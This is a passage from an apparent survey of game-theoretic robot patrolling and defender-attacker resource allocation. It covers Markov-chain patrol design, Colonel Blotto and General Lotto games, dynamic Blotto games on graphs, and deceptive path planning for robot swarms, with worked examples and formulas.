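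This average does not depend on how random the route is. A single patroller on the triangle can follow a fixed tour or pick one of the three corners at random at every step, possibly staying where it is. Either way, it returns to each corner every three steps on average. If an intruder starts at a corner as the patroller leaves it and needs two steps, the fixed tour never catches the intruder, while the random route does with probability $1-(2/3)^2$, or about 56%. If the intruder needs three steps, the fixed tour always catches it and the random route does about 70% of the time.

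The random route also takes longer to reach a given place. On average, the fixed tour takes two steps to reach a randomly chosen corner and the random route takes three, counting a return to the starting corner as one of the possibilities. This average is called the mean hitting time, or Kemeny's constant. On a larger map of $n$ locations, each one step from every other, the average is $(n+1)/2$ for the fixed tour and $n$ for the random route, so complete randomness nearly doubles the time.

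Duan and Bullo find a similar difference on a three-by-three grid where the patroller must visit all nine locations equally often. The fastest chain they found has a mean hitting time of 6.78 steps and is almost a fixed tour. The fastest reversible chain, which makes each move as often as the opposite move, has a mean hitting time of 12.43 steps. The most unpredictable chain on this grid is reversible, so its mean hitting time is at least 12.43 steps.

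They measure the unpredictability of the route by its entropy rate,

$$-\sum_i \pi_i \sum_j p_{ij} \log p_{ij},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of going from location $i$ to location $j$. This is the average uncertainty about the next move. It is zero for a fixed tour.

### Return-time entropy

A patroller can return to a location at predictable times even if its route is unpredictable. An intruder hiding beside one building may never see the rest of the route, but it only needs to know when the patroller will be back. For example, a patroller might return to a central office after each visit and choose its next destination at random. If every round trip takes ten minutes, an observer knows how long the office will be empty without knowing where the patroller is going.

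Duan, George and Bullo (2018), in *Markov Chains with Maximum Return Time Entropy for Robotic Surveillance*, therefore measure the uncertainty about the time between visits. If $T_i$ is the time the patroller takes to return to location $i$, the return-time entropy of the whole route is

$$\sum_i \pi_i H(T_i),$$

where $H(T_i)$ is the entropy of the distribution of return times. The team fixes how often it wants to visit each location and looks for the chain that maximizes this sum.

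If every location is one step from every other, the solution is to choose each destination independently, with probabilities equal to the desired visit frequencies. The return times then follow a geometric distribution, which has the highest entropy of any distribution over whole numbers of steps with the same average. This distribution is also memoryless, meaning that the patroller's chance of coming back at the next step does not depend on how long it has been away, so an intruder gains nothing by waiting.

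No such formula exists when travel times are unequal, so a computer has to search for a good chain step by step. Duan and Bullo do this for a map of 12 locations in San Francisco, using driving times between them and visit frequencies proportional to recorded crime. The search finds a chain that no small change improves, but a better one may exist. In tests by Duan, George and Bullo, the chain with the highest return-time entropy did better against a rational intruder than several other Markov chains.

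High entropy is only a proxy for protection. If an attack takes two steps, the patroller must return within two steps to catch the intruder, and returning after eight steps is no better than returning after nine. A team that knows how long attacks take can maximize the probability of capture directly.

### Choosing the route and the defences together

John, Díaz-García and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Surveillance Stackelberg Game*, do this for a single patroller and an attacker that knows the policy and sees the patroller's position. The attacker chooses the target and time that minimize its chance of capture. An attack on target $i$ lasts $\tau_i$, and each move takes one step.

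They first prove an upper limit on the capture probability that any Markov chain can guarantee. In $\tau_i$ steps, the patroller makes $\pi_i\tau_i$ visits to target $i$ on average, and the chance of at least one visit cannot exceed that average. The guaranteed capture probability is therefore at most the smallest value of $\pi_i\tau_i$ over all targets. For a patroller on the triangle and attacks of two steps, this limit is 2/3, while independent draws achieve 5/9.

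If every location is one step from every other and the patroller draws its destinations independently, the guaranteed capture probability is

$$\min_i \left[\,1-(1-\pi_i)^{\tau_i}\right].$$

The best visit frequencies make an attacker equally likely to be caught at every target, so the patroller visits targets more often if they take less time to breach.

A team can also make attacks take longer by adding locks, walls or other defences. John and colleagues fix the total attack duration and prove that, for the maps and patrols in the last paragraph, the team should divide it as evenly as possible between locations. With a total of six steps on the triangle, for example, two steps at each corner give a capture probability of 56%. Durations of one, two and three steps give only 50%, even if the patroller adjusts its visits.

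An uneven split can be better on other maps. In one example, three locations lie on one side and two on the other, and every move crosses between the sides. The patroller has more locations to choose from on the side with three, so it visits each of them less often. If all five locations have an attack duration of four steps, the capture probability is about 55.6%. Moving two steps of the budget to the side with three locations, for durations of 6, 4 and 4 there and 4 and 2 on the other side, raises it to about 60.1%.

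The patrols in these examples are not always the best possible. John and colleagues prove that their method finds the best Markov chain on a star-shaped map, where every journey passes through a central point. For the other maps, they prove only limits on how far the method's result can fall short of the best.

### Why a patroller needs memory

A patroller whose next move depends only on its current location cannot reliably alternate between two targets separated by a junction. In an example from Kůr and colleagues, targets A and B are at either end of a line, with a junction X in the middle. Each move takes one step and each attack takes four. At X, the patroller cannot remember which target it just visited, so it has to choose between A and B at random. An attacker can wait until the patroller leaves X for B, then strike A. The patroller returns to X two steps later and goes to A only half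 the time, so the attack succeeds with probability 1/2.

A patroller that remembers where it came from can go from A to X to B to X and back to A in exactly four steps. Memory makes its visits regular, so it reaches both targets in time to stop every attack, even though its route is completely predictable and the attacker in this model can see what the patroller remembers.

In other cases, the patroller has to remember more than its last location. Suppose three targets surround a central junction, and an attack takes four steps at the first target and eight at each of the others. A perfect patrol returns to the first target after each visit to one of the others. To follow this route, the patroller needs to distinguish four stages of it at the junction and two at the first target.

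A finite-memory policy gives each location a limited number of memory values. The patroller can choose its next location and memory value at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current ones. Its movement is then a Markov chain on a larger map, in which each location appears once for every memory value it can have. Earlier algorithms could find good probabilities, but a person had to decide how much memory to allow at each location.

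Kůr and colleagues automate that decision:

1. Start with no memory and let an existing algorithm improve the probabilities until it gets stuck.
2. List the attacks that do almost as much damage as the worst one.
3. For each attack and each location, work out which probabilities would have to rise and which would have to fall to reduce the damage.
4. Where different attacks require different changes, give the location a separate memory value for each.
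5. Run the algorithm again, and repeat for as long as the policy improves.

On the line, the patroller at X must favour A to counter the worst attack on A, but favour B to counter the worst attack on B. The method therefore gives X two memory values, which are enough for the perfect patrol.

The method was tested on more than 50 maps, with 200 runs of up to three minutes for each setting. On a map of a two-storey office building, four memory values at every location are enough for a perfect patrol. No run that used four everywhere found such a patrol within the time limit, but the automatic method did. It also did well on random terrain, where extra memory only slowed the search. On large airport maps, it did worse than a simple rule that gives each location as many memory values as it has exits.

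None of these searches is guaranteed to find the best patrol. Deciding whether any patrol can stop every attack is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder. Even deciding whether a patrol can keep the expected damage below a given small amount is NP-hard.

### When the adversary chooses how long to stay

A thief or saboteur may do more damage the longer it stays, and can leave before the patroller returns. Yang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Patrol Security Game*, study an attacker that chooses the time, place and duration of its attack. It gains $h_j(t)$ in step $t$ of an attack on target $j$, and pays a penalty $M$ if the patroller arrives. If the patroller is at location $i$ when the attack begins and takes a random time $T_{ij}$ to reach the target, the attacker's expected gain in step $t$ is

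$$h_j(t)\,\Pr(T_{ij}\ge t) - M\,\Pr(T_{ij}=t).$$

The attacker adds this up over the steps it plans to stay and chooses the most profitable plan.

Yang and colleagues consider three levels of attacker visibility during the patrol. In all three, the attacker knows the patrol policy. With full visibility, it also learns whenever the patroller reaches any location. With local visibility, it sees only when the patroller leaves the attacker's intended target. With no visibility, it cannot time its attack.

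The triangle shows how sight and penalties affect the choice of route. In this example, the attacker gains 1 for every step it stays. The table gives the attacker's best expected gain against a fixed tour and against a patroller that picks each corner with equal probability at every step.

| What the attacker sees | Penalty | Fixed tour | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patroller's position | 0 | 3 | 3 |
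| The patroller's position | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Nothing during the patrol | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Without a penalty for capture, the attacker stays until the patroller arrives, so only the average time to discovery matters. An attacker that sees the patroller can start just as the patroller leaves, and it can expect three steps before discovery under either route. If the attacker can't see the patroller, the fixed tour is better for the defender because it reaches a random corner sooner on average. With a penalty of 3, an attacker that observes the fixed tour can work for two steps and leave safely. Against the random route, it risks capture at every step, and that risk cancels its gain.

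The value of unpredictability relative to frequent visits therefore rises with the attacker's penalty for capture. For an attacker with local visibility and no penalty, Yang and colleagues derive the best visit frequencies. If all moves take one step and each target yields a constant gain per step, the patroller should visit targets in proportion to their gains. With gains of 6, 3 and 2 per step, it should spend 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of its time at the respective targets. The attacker then expects to gain 11 at any target, compared with 18 at the most valuable target if the patroller visits all three equally often in a fixed cycle.

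In general, the best policy is hard to compute. Yang and colleagues therefore look for routes that keep the entropy rate high while limiting the most an attacker could expect to collect during the longest gap between visits. Their simplest method follows a short tour but skips each stop with a fixed probability. With $n$ equally valuable targets and constant gains, skipping half the stops increases the attacker's expected maximum reward by a factor of at most order $\log n$ compared with the full tour. Making the route almost completely random requires skipping nearly every stop, which could raise the factor to as much as order $n\log n$.

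They also propose a random walk that tracks how long each target has gone unvisited, a neural network trained to produce short and varied tours, and a method based on random trees. They compared all four methods with two Markov chains, one with the lowest mean hitting time and one with the highest entropy rate. Most tests used 30 random locations, and one used crime data from 77 neighbourhoods in Denver. They divided the attacker's gain by its gain against a standard deterministic tour, so lower numbers are better for the defender.

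When the damage per step grew linearly and the penalty was 2.18, the attacker's gain was about 4 against the fastest chain and about 0.25 against the neural network's route. When the damage per step was constant, the fastest chain did about as well as the new methods against attackers with local or no visibility. The random walk that tracks unvisited targets did best when penalties were high and the attacker could see the patroller.

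The most random chain did badly on large maps. With constant gains, full visibility and no penalty, the attacker gained 1.2 against it on a map with 50 locations but 174.6 on one with 100. A highly random route through many locations can leave one unvisited for a very long time.

The comparison gives the new methods some advantage. Each of them produced eight to ten routes with different balances between the two goals, while the Markov chains have no setting for that balance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two chains were not designed for damage that grows over time. The results support balancing speed and randomness more strongly than they support any particular algorithm, since none of the four was best throughout.

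### Several robots on a general map

*A Formal Framework for Mobile Robot Patrolling in Arbitrary Environments with Adversaries* (2009) described patrolling as a game between an intruder and one or more patrollers, but most methods for general maps still plan for only one patroller.

| Source | What the method optimizes | Patrollers | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agmon and colleagues | Chance of detection at the weakest segment | Several | Perimeter or fence |
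| Duan and Bullo | Mean hitting time, entropy rate or return-time entropy | One | General |
| John and colleagues | Lowest chance of capture | One | Three special types |
| Kůr and colleagues | Worst expected damage | One | General |
| Yang and colleagues | Balance of attacker's reward and entropy rate | One | General |

Planning joint patrols is difficult because a plan must account for every combination of the robots' positions. Three robots on a map of 12 locations have 1,728 combinations, and each extra robot multiplies that number by 12. Duan and Bullo show how to calculate the average time until the first member of a team reaches a given location, but describe the design of joint patrols as an open problem.

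*Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (De Nittis and Gatti, 2018) reports that planning for several patrolling robots is tractable on lines and closed loops if the robots are identical and all locations have the same features. Planning is hard on general maps, and the robots may also have trouble communicating.

De Nittis and Gatti model a single patroller facing an attacker with several resources. Every target has an alarm, and the attacker can use one strike to draw the patroller away before making another. Misjudging the number of the attacker's resources by just one can make the defender's result worse by an arbitrarily large factor.

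A team can avoid joint planning by dividing the map and giving each robot its own area. The methods for one patroller then apply to each area. However, Agmon and colleagues cite Chevaleyre's finding that robots with separate areas visit each point considerably less often than robots following one another round a shared tour.

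## Theory of contests in which all positions are visible

An adversary that sees the whole deployment before it acts always strikes the empty target. Multiplying each target's value by the chance that it is empty gives the average loss under the die that was optimal for the targets worth 6, 3 and 2:

$$\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac13\cdot 3+\tfrac16\cdot 6 = 3 .$$

As with the coin toss, the team would do better never to move, which loses only 2. Randomizing helps only while the draw is hidden from the adversary. Here the adversary sees it, so any day on which a more valuable target is empty raises the average loss, and no random policy does as well as staying put.

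A team may not know whether its draw is hidden. Suppose the adversary sees the deployment with probability $q$ and otherwise knows only the policy. Rolling the die loses $1+2q$ on average. A half-fixed policy, in which one agent stays at the target worth 6 and the other randomizes with its best odds, loses $1.2+1.2q$. Rolling the die is best when $q$ is below 1/4, the half-fixed policy is best between 1/4 and 2/3, and above 2/3 both agents should stay put.

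### Colonel Blotto games

So far, one agent has been enough to protect a target completely. In the Colonel Blotto game, a defended target can still fall. Two sides each divide a fixed force among several targets at the same time, and the side with the larger force at a target takes it. Émile Borel published the first version in 1921, for equal forces and three equally valuable targets. Gross and Wagner solved the game for two targets and unequal forces in a 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force. The game's name also comes from that memorandum. According to Paarporn and Marden, the 1950 solution remained the state of the art until 2006, when Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal forces and three or more equal targets.

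If an adversary can see how a team has divided its forces, it can beat the team with a force of equal size. Suppose a team spreads six robots evenly over three equal targets. An adversary with six robots sends three to each of two targets and takes both. An uneven division does no better. The adversary can ignore the target with the most defenders, which always has at least two. That leaves at most four defenders at the other two targets, so six robots are enough to outnumber the team by one at each.

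The disadvantage of a visible division grows with the number of targets. With ten equal targets and equal forces that can be divided finely, a team whose division is visible can hold only one target against an opponent that responds well. If both sides hide their divisions and randomize well, each wins five targets on average.

The three targets worth 6, 3 and 2 also show the difference between visible and hidden deployments. Suppose the adversary also has two agents, and the team keeps any target where the two sides have equal numbers. If the adversary can see the deployment, the team should put both agents on the target worth 6 and lose the other two, worth 5 in total. Any other deployment loses at least 6. If the team can choose its deployment at random and hide the choice, it can limit its average loss to 3. It does this by putting both agents on the target worth 6 with probability 1/2,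 one agent each on the targets worth 6 and 3 with probability 1/4, and one each on those worth 3 and 2 with probability 1/4. If the adversary could see each choice, the average loss would rise to 5.5, again more than the team would lose by always keeping both agents on the target worth 6.

Paarporn and Marden present Blotto games as a common framework for problems that researchers in network security, elections and advertising had modelled separately, and argue that control engineers have neglected them. Exact solutions are still missing for the most general case, in which the forces are unequal and the targets have arbitrary values. Much recent work therefore uses a simpler variant called the General Lotto game, in which each side only has to stay within its budget on average. If the team has a budget $X$ and the adversary has $Y$, the team's expected share of the total value is

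$$\frac{X}{2Y}\ \text{ if } X<Y, \qquad 1-\frac{Y}{2X}\ \text{ if } X\ge Y .$$

This share does not depend on the number of targets or their individual values. Paarporn and Marden consider it an accurate approximation to the Blotto game when there are about ten or more targets.

They also give formulas for a team that first places part of its force publicly, then allocates the rest in secret. The best public placement is proportional to the targets' values. The table shows the formulas' results for two team sizes.

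| Team's total force | All hidden | Half public | All public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the adversary's | 50% | 46% | 0% |
| Twice the adversary's | 75% | 73% | 50% |

Public resources are always worth less than hidden ones, but how much less depends on how much of the force is revealed. A team that reveals half its force loses only two to four percentage points, because the adversary still has to guess where the rest will go. The team loses far more if it then reveals the other half.

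Secrecy is so valuable here because a slightly larger force takes the whole target. Under another rule that Paarporn and Marden describe, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a team with $x$ units at a target against $y$ keeps a fraction $x/(x+y)$ of its value. A team with $X$ units in total against $Y$ can then keep at least $X/(X+Y)$ of the total value by spreading its force in proportion to value, even if the adversary sees every unit. No random policy can guarantee more, because the adversary can limit the team to that share by spreading its own force in proportion to value too.

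At the other extreme, the defender may have to hold every target, as when one breach compromises a whole computer network. In General Lotto, a defender with $n$ targets does only as well as it would in an ordinary contest against $n$ times the attacker's force. It should draw one random amount and place it at every target, while the attacker should send everything to one target chosen at random. With three targets, the defender needs three times the attacker's force for an even chance of holding them all. This result depends on the attacker's budget being a limit only on average. If the attacker can never send more than $Y$, a defender with $3Y$ can place $Y$ at each of the three targets and cannot lose.

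### The dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto game

In standard Blotto games, commanders can place forces at any location. In *Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Game* (Shishika, Guan and colleagues, 2021), forces must instead travel across a map. The rules are the same as in the earlier example where six defenders lost to two attackers. The defender moves first in each turn, and the attacker wins if it then outnumbers the defender at any key location.

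This order is the worst case for the defender. The defender also has no reason to randomize, because the attacker always sees the defender's latest move before replying. The defender does benefit from being able to see the attacker too.

The analysis starts from each side's reachable set, which contains every arrangement it can reach in one turn. If $y_j$ is the number of attackers at location $j$, the defender is safe for the current turn only if its number at every key location $i$ satisfies

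$$x_i \ \ge \sum_{j \to i} y_j ,$$

where the sum covers every location from which an attacker can reach $i$ in one move, including $i$ itself if robots can stay there. The defender must prepare for each of these possible moves, although the attackers can carry out only one combination of them. A single attacker that can reach three key locations therefore ties down three defenders.

In the example with six defending robots and two attacking robots, this condition required at least one defending robot at the first location and two at each of the others. The defender had enough robots and lost only because it moved them badly.

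On a one-way ring of three locations, a defender with two robots can hold off an attacker with one. The attacker's robot can stay where it is or move to the next location. The defender puts one robot at the attacker's location and one at the next. Whenever the attacker advances, both defending robots advance too, so the attacker never finds an empty location. Shishika and colleagues prove that two defending robots per attacking robot are enough on a ring of any length, provided the defender can reach a safe arrangement on its first move.

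In the running example, two agents cannot bring the loss at three targets below 1, even with the best random draw hidden from the adversary. On the ring, two robots can fully protect three locations even though every move is visible, because the attacker can threaten only two locations at a time and the defender sees which two.

### Looking more than one turn ahead

An arrangement that is safe now may leave the defender unable to respond next turn. Guan and colleagues deal with this by working backwards. They begin with an attacker whose robots all move together. Let $S_0(i)$ be the set of arrangements that are safe for the current turn when the attacker is at location $i$, and let $R(x)$ be the defender's reachable set from arrangement $x$. The arrangements that are safe for $k$ further turns are then

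$$S_k(i)=\{\,x\in S_0(i) : R(x)\cap S_{k-1}(j)\ne\varnothing \text{ for every move } i\to j\,\}.$$

An arrangement belongs to the set if it is safe now and, wherever the attacker goes, the defender can reach an arrangement that is safe for $k-1$ further turns.

For example, suppose five key locations A, B, C, D and E are in a row, and each robot can stay still or move to a neighbouring location. One attacker faces three defenders.

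1. The attacker is at A and can reach only A and B. The defender needs a robot at each of them, and its third robot can be anywhere.
2. The attacker moves to B, from which it can reach A, B and C. The defender now needs a robot at all three.
3. If the third robot was at E, it can get only as far as D. One of the other two could move to C, but that would leave A or B empty. The arrangement A, B and E is therefore in $S_0(A)$ but not in $S_1(A)$.
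4. If the third robot was anywhere else, the defender can cover A, B and C in time. It can then keep its robots side by side and follow the attacker along the row indefinitely.

The computer repeats the calculation until the sets stop shrinking. Any arrangement that remains in them protects the key locations forever. On every map with two-way links that Guan and colleagues tried, the calculation took no more rounds than there were locations, but they have not proved that this always holds.

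### The minimum force for a guarantee

The safe sets also give the smallest number of defenders per attacker that can guarantee a defence, which Guan and colleagues call the critical resource ratio. This ratio is at least the largest number of key locations that an attacker can threaten from one place. If robots can stand still, it is at most the number of key locations, because the defender could permanently match the attacker's whole force at each of them. The ratio can be much closer to the lower limit. For example, three defenders per attacker are enough for a row of any length.

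The lower limit is not always sufficient. Shishika and colleagues describe a map of five locations on which an attacker can threaten at most three at once. Three defenders can survive one turn, but the attacker then moves to a position from which it can threaten a different set of three. One defender is too far away to help, so the attacker wins on the following turn.

The attacker gains nothing by splitting its force. The defender can match each group of attackers with a group of defenders proportional to its size, and divide that group whenever the attackers divide. On the ring, suppose one attacker is at the first location and two are at the second. The defender's groups together place one, three and two robots at the three locations. If the first attacker and one of the other two then advance, each group follows its own attackers, and the numbers become one, two and three, still six in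 total. Because safe arrangements remain safe when combined in this way, a force that can stop the attackers in one concentrated group can also stop them when they split into any number of smaller groups.

Adding a route can help either side, since both can use it. Guan and colleagues start with a one-way ring of five locations on which robots must move every turn. One defending robot can follow one attacking robot forever. If one link becomes two-way, the defender needs five robots. Making the neighbouring link two-way as well reduces that to four. If robots can instead wait at one particular location, the number falls to three.

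The minimum force a defender needs per attacker may not be a whole number. On one map of six locations, it is 3.5 units to survive for two turns and 4 to survive forever. The theory allows fractional forces, so a team of robots must also check that the safe set contains an arrangement of whole robots.

Guan and colleagues tested the method with physical robots on a map with five key locations and two places where attackers could appear. They calculated that they needed four defenders per attacker. Eight defenders held off two attackers, but when they removed one defender, the attackers broke through.

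These results depend on the attacker moving second. In *Double Oracle Algorithm for Game-Theoretic Robot Allocation on Graphs* (An and Zhou, 2023), both sides see the current positions but move at the same time, and the side that holds more locations wins. In one example, each side has five robots on five locations and initially holds one location, with the rest tied or empty. Red moves a robot between two tied locations, winning one and losing the other. At the same time, Blue moves a robot into an empty location and takes a three-to-two lead. Neither side knows the other's next move, so the solution is generally a pair of random policies. An and Zhou calculate it by starting with a few moves for each side and repeatedly adding each side's best reply, much as column generation does for security games.

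*Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) studies a contest in which the attacker can destroy one asset after another. The defender chooses a new policy each period, and the attacker sees the probability that each asset is covered but not which assets are actually covered. Covering an asset can make it more attractive to attack, because an asset that survives can be attacked again later. The defender's best policy may even leave part of its force unused.

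### When the defender sees only part of the map

A real defender may see attackers only when they come close. Chen, Ferguson and colleagues (2022), in *Path Defense in Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Games (dDAB) with Limited Information*, consider a defender that must hold every location on a shortest route between two points. The attacker sees all the defenders, but the defender sees only attackers within $k$ steps of the route. If the route has $m$ locations, and $r$ is the remainder when $m$ is divided by $2k+3$, the number of defenders needed per attacker is

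$$3\left\lfloor \frac{m}{2k+3}\right\rfloor + \min(r,3) .$$

Three defenders standing side by side can block one nearby attacker because the route is a shortest one. A place off the route can link directly to at most three locations on it, and those must be consecutive, since otherwise there would be a shortcut.

The defender divides the route into sections of $2k+3$ locations and puts three robots in the middle of each, leaving $k$ unguarded locations on either side. If an attacker comes into view $k$ steps from the end of a section, the defenders have just enough time to get there first. Any shorter section left over needs at most three robots. The formula gives the following numbers for a route of 23 locations.

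| Steps the defender can see from the route | Defenders per attacker |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23 |
| 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 |

A defender that can see only the route must guard every location on it. Seeing one step beyond the route reduces the number of robots needed per attacker by eight, while going from five steps to ten reduces it by only three. Up to a certain range, better sensors may therefore be a cheaper way to protect a long route than more robots. The formula gives the number of robots needed in the worst possible surroundings, so a defender that knows its map may need fewer.

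### Announcing an allocation

A team can also choose to reveal part of its allocation. *When showing your hand pays off* (Chandan, Paarporn and Marden, 2020) adds this option to the General Lotto game. The weaker side may publicly commit some of its force to one target. The adversary then either matches that force and takes the target, or gives it up. Both sides contest the remaining targets as in the standard game.

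In a contest between only two sides, the weaker side provably never gains by publicly committing units to a target in advance. Suppose a team with 2 units faces an adversary with 4 over targets worth 6, 3 and 2. Without an announcement, the team keeps a quarter of the total value on average, or 2.75. If it announces that one unit will go to the target worth 6, the adversary matches it with one unit and takes the target. The team then has one unit against three, and on average keeps about 0.83 from the other two targets, which are worth 5 together.

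Announcing a deployment can help a team whose adversary is also fighting someone else. Suppose the team has 10 units and targets worth 10 in total, a second defender has 45 units and targets worth 180, and their common adversary has 100 units. The adversary does best to send 10 units against the team and 90 against the second defender, so the team keeps targets worth 5 on average. Now suppose the team publicly commits one unit to a target worth 3. The adversary matches that unit and takes the target. Its other 99 units can now gain more against the second defender than against the team, so it sends them all there, and the team keeps its remaining targets, worth 7.

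The announcement lowers the second defender's average from 45 to about 40.9, and the two defenders together do worse than before. Chandan and colleagues assume that each defender cares only about its own targets. A team with a shared goal would have no reason to make this announcement.

Paarporn and Marden describe another public move that can help both defenders, in which one openly transfers resources to the other before the adversary divides its force. Suppose the first defender has 50 units and targets worth 10, the second has 10 units and targets worth 128, and the adversary has 100 units. The adversary sends 20 units against the first defender and 80 against the second, and each defender keeps targets worth 8 on average. If the first gives 10 units to the second, the adversary does best to send everything against the second. The first defender then keeps all its targets, worth 10, and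 the second keeps 12.8 on average because it now has twice as many units.

The transfer works only if the adversary sees it, since otherwise the adversary would have no reason to change how it divides its resources. Discarding resources never helps, even when the adversary can see it. A defender can sometimes gain by surrendering a target outright because, as with the announcement, the adversary then has less to gain by fighting that defender.

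## Theory and algorithms for hiding what the team is trying to protect or reach

An adversary that sees every agent's position may still not know what the agents are protecting or trying to reach. Suppose one agent guards three targets worth 6, 3 and 2. If the adversary knows the value of each target, the agent should stay at the one worth 6, and the team loses 3. If the adversary knows the three values but not which target has which, it can infer that the guarded target is worth 6. It still has to guess between the other two, so the team loses 2.5 on average. With two agents, hiding this information doesn't help, because the adversary strikes the one unguarded target.

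The agent in this example has no reason to guard anything but the most valuable target. A decoy is a target or final allocation that the team only pretends to care about. It helps the team when the adversary wastes time or effort reacting to it. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) cites earlier work that explains the Normandy invasion this way, with the Allies sending resources to places they did not intend to attack so that the Germans would misjudge where the landing would be.

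### What the adversary expects to see

Chen and colleagues study a large team whose adversary must guess which final allocation the team is heading for. The adversary chooses from a short list of allocations, such as half the agents at each of two goals. The team's movement is modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (here, locations on a map), the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of moving to each next state, which depend only on the current state and action. Every agent follows the same random policy $\pi$, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(s,a)$. With many agents, the team behaves like a fluid, so the planner can control its density at each location instead of tracking individuals.

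To mislead the adversary, the team needs a model of what the adversary expects. Psychological experiments suggest that observers expect movement to be purposeful and efficient. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that an adversary who believes the team is aiming for allocation $\sigma_i$ expects the policy $\bar\pi_i$ that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(c(s_t,a_t)-\beta H(\pi(s_t,\cdot))\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{reach } g)=\sigma_i(g)\ \text{for every goal } g .$$

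Here $c$ is the cost of a move and $H$ is the entropy of the choice of action. This applies the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume no more regularity than the evidence supports. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the adversary expects agents to take the lowest-cost routes, and as $\beta$ grows, it expects them to wander more. Each move must cost at least $\beta$ times the logarithm of the number of available actions, since otherwise the expected agents might wander forever. With four directions and $\beta=6$, this minimum is about 8.3, and the simulations use 10.

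The constraint fixes only the average allocation. If ten agents each follow a policy that leads to each of two goals with probability 1/2, they split five and five only a quarter of the time. The method therefore suits swarms better than small teams.

### Exaggeration and ambiguity

Chen and colleagues measure deception by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution $Q_1$ departs from another, $Q_2$:

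$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_1\|Q_2)=\sum_x Q_1(x)\log\frac{Q_1(x)}{Q_2(x)} .$$

Let $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\bar\pi_i)$ be the divergence between the routes the team takes and those the adversary would expect for allocation $i$. It is zero when the two are identical. Let allocation 1 be the true one.

A team that exaggerates tries to look as if it is pursuing a decoy allocation $i$ by maximizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\bar\pi_1)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\bar\pi_i)$. This difference is the average log-likelihood ratio of each agent's route under the decoy to that under the true allocation, which an adversary would calculate in a likelihood-ratio test. A team that seeks ambiguity instead minimizes the largest of the divergences $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\bar\pi_i)$, so that its movements fit every allocation on the list about equally well.

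For example, suppose three roads leave the team's base. The adversary expects 10%, 30% and 60% of the agents on the left, middle and right roads under the true allocation, and 60%, 30% and 10% under the decoy.

| Behaviour | Left, middle, right | Divergence from true | Divergence from decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | 100%, 0%, 0% | 2.30 | 0.51 |
| Ambiguity | 31%, 38%, 31% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
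| Everyone in the middle | 0%, 100%, 0% | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Each agent on the left road multiplies the odds in favour of the decoy by six. An adversary that starts with even odds is 86% sure of the decoy after seeing one agent there and 97% sure after seeing two. Sending everyone down the middle also leaves the odds unchanged, but it scores worse on ambiguity because the adversary would not expect it under either allocation.

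The team must still reach its true goals, so it deceives for the first $T$ steps and then heads for them as quickly as possible. Without this switch the divergence could become infinite, because an agent that ends at a goal outside the decoy allocation does something that has zero probability under the decoy behaviour.

Let $x_t(s,a)$ be the density of agents that take action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$, and let $R(x)$ be the total time agents spend travelling after the deceptive phase. For exaggeration towards allocation $i$, the team solves

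$$\max_x\ \sum_{t\le T}\sum_{s,a}x_t(s,a)\log\frac{\bar\pi_i(s,a)}{\bar\pi_1(s,a)}-R(x).$$

A small constant added to both probabilities keeps the logarithm finite. This is a linear program, and the team solves one for each decoy and keeps the best answer. For ambiguity, it solves a single convex program:

$$\min_{x,z}\ z+R(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad z\ge\sum_{t\le T}\sum_{s,a}x_t(s,a)\log\frac{\pi_t(s,a)}{\bar\pi_i(s,a)}\ \text{for every } i,$$

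where $\pi_t(s,a)$ is the share of the agents in state $s$ at step $t$ that take action $a$. In both programs, the density that leaves each location must equal the density that enters it or starts there, and the density that arrives at each goal must match the true allocation:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s,a}x_t(s,a)\,P(g\mid s,a)=\sigma_1(g)\ \text{for every goal } g .$$

In a simulation on a 10×10 grid, the team could be split evenly between goals 1 and 2 or between goals 2 and 3. With $T=5$, the exaggerating team first moved as the decoy allocation would require, then turned towards its true goals. The ambiguous team first took the only route plausible under both allocations. The programs are small, with at most 2,400 densities to choose on this map.

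These plans cover the whole journey, so a team has to recalculate if the map or its goals change. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) plans only a few steps at a time. Each agent lists its possible short routes and gives each a cost $C$ that combines progress towards the true goal with the chosen kind of deception. It then picks a route at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda C}$, so a smaller $\lambda$ makes the choice more random. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the team if the agents' costs are independent, but exponentially if each agent's best route depends on the others' routes. For example, three agents with four moves and three steps of lookahead have 192 routes to check separately, but 262,144 joint ones.

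Both methods assume the adversary takes the team's movements at face value. If it knew that the team always exaggerated, it would take a crowd on the left road as proof that the team wanted to go right.

### The Deceptive Resource Allocation Game

*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* avoids this weakness by letting the adversary know the team's policy. At each step of its Deceptive Resource Allocation Game, the defender adds a unit of resources to one asset while an attacker moves across a map. Only the defender knows which asset is real, but the attacker sees where each unit goes. The game ends when the attacker reaches any asset or runs out of time.

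The attacker starts with a probability $b(\theta)$ that asset $\theta$ is the real one. If the defender allocates to asset $v$ with probability $\tau^\theta(v)$ when $\theta$ is real, then the attacker's belief after seeing a unit go to $v$ follows from Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta)=\frac{b(\theta)\,\tau^\theta(v)}{\sum_{\theta'}b(\theta')\,\tau^{\theta'}(v)} .$$

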